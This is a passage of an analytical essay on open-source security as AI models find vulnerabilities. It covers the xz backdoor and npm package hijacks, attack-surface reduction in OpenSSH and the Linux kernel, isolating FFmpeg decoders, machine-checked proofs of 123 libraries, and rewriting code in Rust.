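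Contest entrants are a good stand-in for skilled attackers because they find flaws independently and keep them secret until the contest. If Mozilla's patches broke five of their six exploits, defenders were finding flaws that capable attackers would also have found, and fixing them in time. In that case, q was high for those flaws.

Teams also withdraw for other reasons, such as an exploit that works only some of the time. Mozilla had fixed so many flaws that spring that nobody can credit the withdrawals to one patch or one model, and six entries are a tiny sample. Firefox is an easy case for patching because it updates itself and Mozilla employs the people who write the fixes. The result is much weaker evidence about FFmpeg, because other companies' products contain old copies of it.

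### The missing comparison

None of this evidence includes a control group of similar flaws that nobody in the programmes reported. Anthropic could create one without much extra delay. By November it had about 31,600 candidates that no outside firm had reviewed, so it already has to decide which to handle first. For flaws below the highest severity, it could randomise the order and record how many of the waiting flaws other people found or attackers used. That would measure q and s directly.

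An experiment that counted only attacks would need far too many flaws. If attackers use about 0.45 per cent of flaws, it would need roughly 10,000 in each group to have a good chance of detecting that the programme had halved that rate. Independent discovery is much more common than attack, so counting independent discoveries would give an answer sooner.

Another possible measure is the cost of finding a flaw, which Ozment and Schechter suggested in 2006 might be more informative than the number of reports. By that standard the kernel became easier to attack between July and October, as OpenAI's fees per privilege escalation fell by more than half. If patching is depleting the stock of flaws, the cost should rise when the same model searches again. If better models keep lowering the cost, attacks may get cheaper even while defenders make progress.

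### Tampering with packages

None of these measures covers deliberately malicious code. In the xz backdoor of 2024, the attacker hid part of the code in compressed test files and put the code that activated it only in the release archive that distributions downloaded, not in the public source repository. A model scanning the repository would have missed part of the attack. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, uncovered it after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second too long.

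Attackers can also take over a maintainer's account. In September 2025 they tricked the maintainer of several very popular JavaScript packages, including chalk and debug, into giving up login details, and published versions that redirected cryptocurrency payments. Together the packages had more than two billion downloads a week, and the malicious versions were available for about two hours. Later that month a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of hundreds of other packages. Hijackings continued in 2026.

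Fast updating helps against n-days but makes this kind of attack worse. A company that waited a few days before installing any new version would have avoided the September packages, but would also have left known flaws open for those days. A reasonable compromise is to delay routine updates and install security fixes promptly, preferably from a distribution that backports them. This can still fail, because an attacker who controls a project can label a malicious release as a security fix.

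AI models might help by comparing each release archive with the public source and flagging anything that appears only in the archive. But the scanning programmes could also make takeovers easier by sending maintainers more reports than they can handle. The xz maintainer was working alone and had written publicly about having little capacity for the project, while unfamiliar accounts complained about slow progress and pressed for a second maintainer. A volunteer with fifty unanswered vulnerability reports may be just as willing to accept a stranger as a second maintainer.

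## Shrinking the exposed code instead of fixing flaws one by one

Every vulnerability report takes maintainers' time, and every published fix shows attackers where a flaw was. Developers can sometimes avoid both problems by deleting code that few people need, or by restructuring a program so that untrusted input never reaches that code. This also protects against flaws nobody has found yet, because attackers cannot exploit a flaw in code they cannot trigger.

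Anthropic has also begun to recommend shrinking the exposed code. By November, it had reported eight times as many open-source flaws as it knew maintainers had patched. Rohlf (2026) argues in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code* that fixing flaws one by one scales poorly, because repairing even a critical flaw gives developers no information about the rest.

### When removal beats patching

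The main drawback of publishing a fix is e, the chance that somebody turns it into an exploit. If a change only blocks access to some code, an attacker who reads it learns which code older versions expose but still has to find a flaw there, so e is much smaller. Once installed, the change also stops attackers who already have an exploit for the blocked code. But a phone that gets kernel fixes six months late would get this change just as late.

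The gain depends on how much the exposed code shrinks. Suppose again that attackers have a 1 per cent chance of finding any particular flaw. With 100 reachable flaws, they have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. If developers block access to a fifth of the flaws, the chance falls only to 55 per cent. If they block access to nine-tenths, it falls to about 10 per cent. To achieve the same reduction by patching, they would have to find and fix 90 separate flaws.

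Removal therefore works best on large amounts of code that hardly anyone uses, especially if nobody has tested it much. It doesn't help with code that everyone needs. FFmpeg's 16-year-old flaw was in its H.264 decoder, and curl's October flaw was in uploads over HTTP/2. Few users would give up either feature.

### Anthropic's study of 25 projects

Rohlf had Claude examine 25 widely used open-source projects, with more than five million lines of code in five languages. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* that Claude first listed over 17,000 configuration options and picked out 3,842 that affect a security control. It then searched for code that the default settings expose unnecessarily, settings that weaken protection when combined, and complex code that runs before a security check.

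Many of the 493 issues Claude flagged are places where a stranger can reach more code than necessary, so it is misleading to call them all flaws, as some headlines did. Eleven of the projects should do real work only for logged-in users, but all eleven exposed extra code before login. Anthropic said these findings were not immediately exploitable by themselves.

The clashes between settings are more alarming. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) reports 162 security-sensitive combinations of settings that the software accepted without an error, a warning or an explanation in the documentation. Of these, 94 silently switched off a protection.

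Some flaws appear only when two settings are combined. In four unrelated projects, an administrator can block a computer by name, which requires the server to look up the name for each visitor's numerical address. If another setting turns those lookups off, the server compares the blocked name with the numerical address, finds no match and lets the visitor in. In another project, one setting requires every client to prove its identity with a certificate, and a second setting, which should only delay that check, cancels it. That conflict had existed for 21 years. Nobody knows how many servers use these combinations, so the practical danger is hard to judge.

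Claude confirms its findings by running the software and tracing what executes. Where the default settings expose too much, it also writes the missing restriction, then runs the project's own tests and a separate set on both the original and the changed program. The results must be identical, and a person reviews any restriction that would change behaviour under other settings. These checks are sensible because many AI-written patches stop a crash but break a feature, though the tests could miss a break in a rarely used feature that has no test.

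Anthropic plans to add these checks to OSS Scanner. Overloaded maintainers may well handle such reports last, because none comes with an exploit.

### What changed in OpenSSH

The study's main example is OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Its server program must respond to connections before it has verified who is connecting, so anyone on the internet can try to exploit a flaw in that early code.

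In July 2026, OpenSSH 10.4 added an experimental digital signature type intended to resist quantum computers. Help Net Security's *OpenSSH 10.4 arrives with security fixes and a post-quantum signature option* (2026) notes that the feature was off by default. However, the server processed a visitor's key before checking whether it allowed that key type, so strangers could reach about 4,500 lines of new cryptographic code even on servers whose administrators had explicitly excluded the algorithm.

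Anthropic reported the problem and supplied patches. Version 10.5 moved the check earlier, but Claude then found that an unauthenticated user could misstate the key's type, and that the code for handling certificates could still reach the signature code. Version 10.6 put the checks inside the code that reads the keys. According to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*, unauthenticated users can no longer reach some 20 per cent of the code that was previously exposed to them.

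That is a good result for a small change, but less impressive than it sounds. If the 4,500 lines make up the whole fifth, strangers could previously reach about 22,500 lines, and the change roughly undid what version 10.4 had added three months earlier.

The reduction may not last either. Help Net Security's *OpenSSH 10.6 enables a post-quantum signature algorithm, so experimental keys need replacing* (2026) reports that the same release enabled the new post-quantum signature type. Root.cz's *OpenSSH mění výchozí klíče na ECDSA NIST P-384* reports that the developers have since made it the preferred type for the next release. A server that accepts these keys presumably has to run the code for anyone who offers one. Constantin reports that the security researcher Halvar Flake called attack surface reduction "the one thing that reliably works", but here the reduction took two releases, and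 new features can reverse it.

### Deleting old kernel code

Kernel developers have been deleting code mainly to save their own time. In April 2026 the developer Andrew Lunn proposed removing drivers for network cards that fit the obsolete ISA and PCMCIA slots, most of which date from the last century. Phoronix's *Linux May Drop Old Network Drivers* explains that the drivers had needed little work from maintainers until newcomers with AI tools and fuzzers began reporting bugs in them. Lunn saw little sense in fixing drivers that might have no users.

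Maruccia reports in *Linux may drop legacy network drivers amid surge in AI-generated bug reports* that the proposal covered about 27,600 lines in 40 files. Lunn gave each driver its own patch so that the project could restore that driver if somebody still had the card, ran a modern kernel and would maintain the code. By late November, the kernel's recent removals included old ISA, PCMCIA, amateur radio and ISDN code, according to Larabel in *Linux Dropping Last Of The 1980's VersaModular Eurocard "VME" vme_user Code*.

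On 27 November Torvalds approved deleting another 8,931 lines, which supported VME, an early-1980s way of connecting circuit boards. The code had no maintainer and had been in the staging area since 2022. According to Clubic's *Las des signalements de failles générés par l'IA*, Kroah-Hartman said nobody used the driver any more, while language models kept searching it for security holes. He did not say how many reports there were or whether any were correct.

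Linux developers were deleting old code before AI reports became a burden. Version 6.13 removed the unmaintained ReiserFS file system and 107,000 lines of old drivers from staging. *More Kernel Bitrot* (Larabel, 2024) describes a driver for a 2007 server processor that, from at least 2015 until 2022, failed every time it started, and hardly anyone seems to have noticed. Keeping such code used to take almost no work, but AI reports now create more.

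The kernel deletions do little for most users' security. Lunn's patches covered less than 0.1 per cent of the kernel, and a driver for a network card normally runs only on a machine that has the card. When OpenAI's agents looked for code that an ordinary user's program could reach, they skipped 93 per cent of the kernel. The 4,500 lines in OpenSSH mattered more than the 27,600 in Linux because strangers could reach them on ordinary servers. The kernel deletions are still worthwhile because reports on dead drivers take time away from reports on live code.

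Some users may lose support for their hardware. VME hardware ran industrial automation, measuring equipment and military computers, according to Gerke in *Linux entfernt Treiber für Industrie- und Militärhardware*. The kernel developers tried the deletion in a test version and heard no complaints, but this is weak evidence that nobody needs the drivers, because a factory with a thirty-year-old controller is unlikely to run test versions of Linux.

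Anyone who still depends on the driver can stay on an old kernel, maintain the code privately or replace equipment that works. Staying on an old kernel is easiest at first, but those machines eventually miss fixes for the rest of the kernel. Deleting the driver to save maintainers' time could therefore leave them less safe than before. Lunn's offer to restore a driver for anyone who will maintain it seems fair, since volunteers cannot support hardware indefinitely for owners they never hear from.

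### FFmpeg's rare decoders

FFmpeg's developers have a harder choice, because people still occasionally use its rare formats. Deleting the decoder for the 1995 game would have ended the argument with Google about it. But people value FFmpeg because it plays almost anything, and an archive with old recordings may have no other free program that can open them.

FFmpeg could instead leave out rare decoders by default. Anyone who compiles it can already choose which decoders to include, as Chrome's developers do. Changing the default would protect companies that never thought about the choice. It would do less for desktop Linux, because distributions would probably switch the decoders back on for users who expect every file to play.

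A program can also give FFmpeg a list of permitted formats each time it opens a file. A site that accepts videos from phones needs only a few formats, and with a short list no upload could reach the game decoder. Archivists would lose nothing. Rare decoders have also had less testing than popular ones, so they probably contain more flaws per line, and a short list may reduce the risk by a larger proportion than it reduces the exposed code.

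A short list of permitted decoders doesn't protect a video site from flaws in the H.264 decoder, which the site has to permit. The site needs to isolate that decoder by running it as a separate process that can only read one video and write the result. An attacker who takes over the process then gets access to that video but not the rest of the server.

OpenSSH has separated its privileged and unprivileged work since March 2002, according to JFrog's *Examining OpenSSH Sandboxing and Privilege Separation*. Its developers later began splitting the server into separate programs. Root.cz's *Démon sshd se rozdělí do několika binárek* describes a small program that listens for connections and starts another to handle each user's session. The small program is easier to check, and the other doesn't need to listen on the network.

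Isolation has drawbacks as well. FFmpeg is a library that runs inside other programs, so the developers of each product have to build the isolation themselves. Passing video between processes also takes some time and memory. The isolated process still uses the kernel, so an attacker could try to escape with one of the many local privilege escalations that AI models have been finding. But the attacker would then need two working exploits instead of one, and a good set-up also blocks most requests to the kernel. Anyone who processes strangers' videos should probably isolate FFmpeg and accept only a short list of formats. FFmpeg can then keep its rare decoders for the people who want them.

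### Proofs for 123 libraries

Developers can also keep the code and prove that it lacks a certain kind of flaw. Experts have done this by hand for decades, but it took years even for small programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) notes that the libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz service.

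Each library already had fuzzing harnesses, but a fuzzer can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. There are about 10²⁴ inputs of ten bytes, and trying them all at a million a second would take some 38 billion years. Claude turned each harness into a precise mathematical claim, roughly that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail with a memory error. It then wrote a proof of the claim or found out why the claim was false.

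The proofs came to about 180 million lines, far too many for anyone to read, so the proof checker Rocq verified them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains how this works in Lean, a similar system, where a small, old-fashioned piece of software tests each logical step. People therefore have to trust only the checker and the statement of what Claude proved, not Claude's reasoning.

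Hundreds of the obstacles to proving the claims turned out to be real bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and over two gigabytes of memory, and testers rarely run fuzzers on files that big.

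A scan that finds nothing doesn't show how many flaws remain. These proofs rule out a whole class of failure, but only under conditions listed in РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*.

| The proofs cover | They do not cover |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points, about two per library | Functions that those harnesses never call |
| Programs compiled for RISC-V processors | The separate versions compiled for most phones and servers |
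| A single thread in a simplified model of Linux | Flaws that need two threads to interfere with each other |
| Memory errors and crashes | Wrong results, such as sending a password to the wrong site |

The most serious gap at present is probably that the proofs cover only one type of processor, while most servers and nearly all phones use others. Claude proved facts about the compiled instructions, not the C source, and a compiler can translate the same source differently for each processor. The repairs Claude made along the way still help everyone.

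Extending the proofs to rule out wrong results requires somebody to write down what the right result is. Metz points out this difficulty in *Cyber Defence* and adds that designers cannot foresee everything that happens once people use a program. Compression is an easy case because a public standard defines it, and Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows that standard. Curl's rules about which site may receive which password are much harder to state completely.

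A small Anthropic experiment suggests that written rules help a model find more bugs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs and had it argue informally that the code was correct. It found eight of the bugs, and all 21 when the researchers also supplied the rule that each bug broke. Part of the improvement must come from the hint about where to look, but a project that writes down its rules gives a model the same hint.

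Proofs also need upkeep, because each new release is a different program. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code that had been proved correct seven years earlier and had not changed, but no longer passed a newer version of the proof tool. Repairing the proof would have taken several days, so Ochem gave the job to an AI agent. Ochem's employer sells proof tools, but this problem is a drawback of its own product. Free scans of each release would be little use to a volunteer project if somebody then had to repair its proofs by hand.

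### Rewriting in memory-safe languages

A rewrite in Rust would remove most memory errors without a separate proof. The guarantee depends on Rust's compiler, in which Anthropic's researchers recently found a bug, but the risk from compiler bugs is small compared with the risk from memory errors in ordinary C.

Stenberg has refused for years to rewrite curl. It runs on about a hundred operating systems, some of which have a C compiler but no Rust compiler. Thousands of programs depend on the details of how libcurl behaves, and new code would bring new bugs. Most of curl's vulnerabilities also do not come from the use of C, so a perfect rewrite would have prevented only about 17 per cent of those confirmed in 2026 up to November.

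That percentage understates the benefit, because the October flaw, by far the most serious of the year, was a memory error. But a rewrite would also lose the benefit of much of the testing done on the existing code. etn.se's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos* lists AI tools from five companies, including AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, that curl's developers had already used to find bugs by May. A new program would not have been through any of that testing, and a team of seven would have to maintain both versions for years.

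Curl has tried replacing parts of its code. It accepted an optional HTTP component written in Rust, but dropped it after about four years because too few users and developers took an interest. Lack of interest is a weaker objection to this approach now that models can write much of the code, though somebody would still have to review it.

Google has had more success with Android by writing new code in Rust and leaving most of the old C and C++ alone. It reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent. Old code improves as people fix it, so most of the benefit comes from not adding new memory errors. The approach suits the kernel, which gets new drivers in every release and already accepts some in Rust. It helps curl and FFmpeg less because much of their risk is in code that is decades old.
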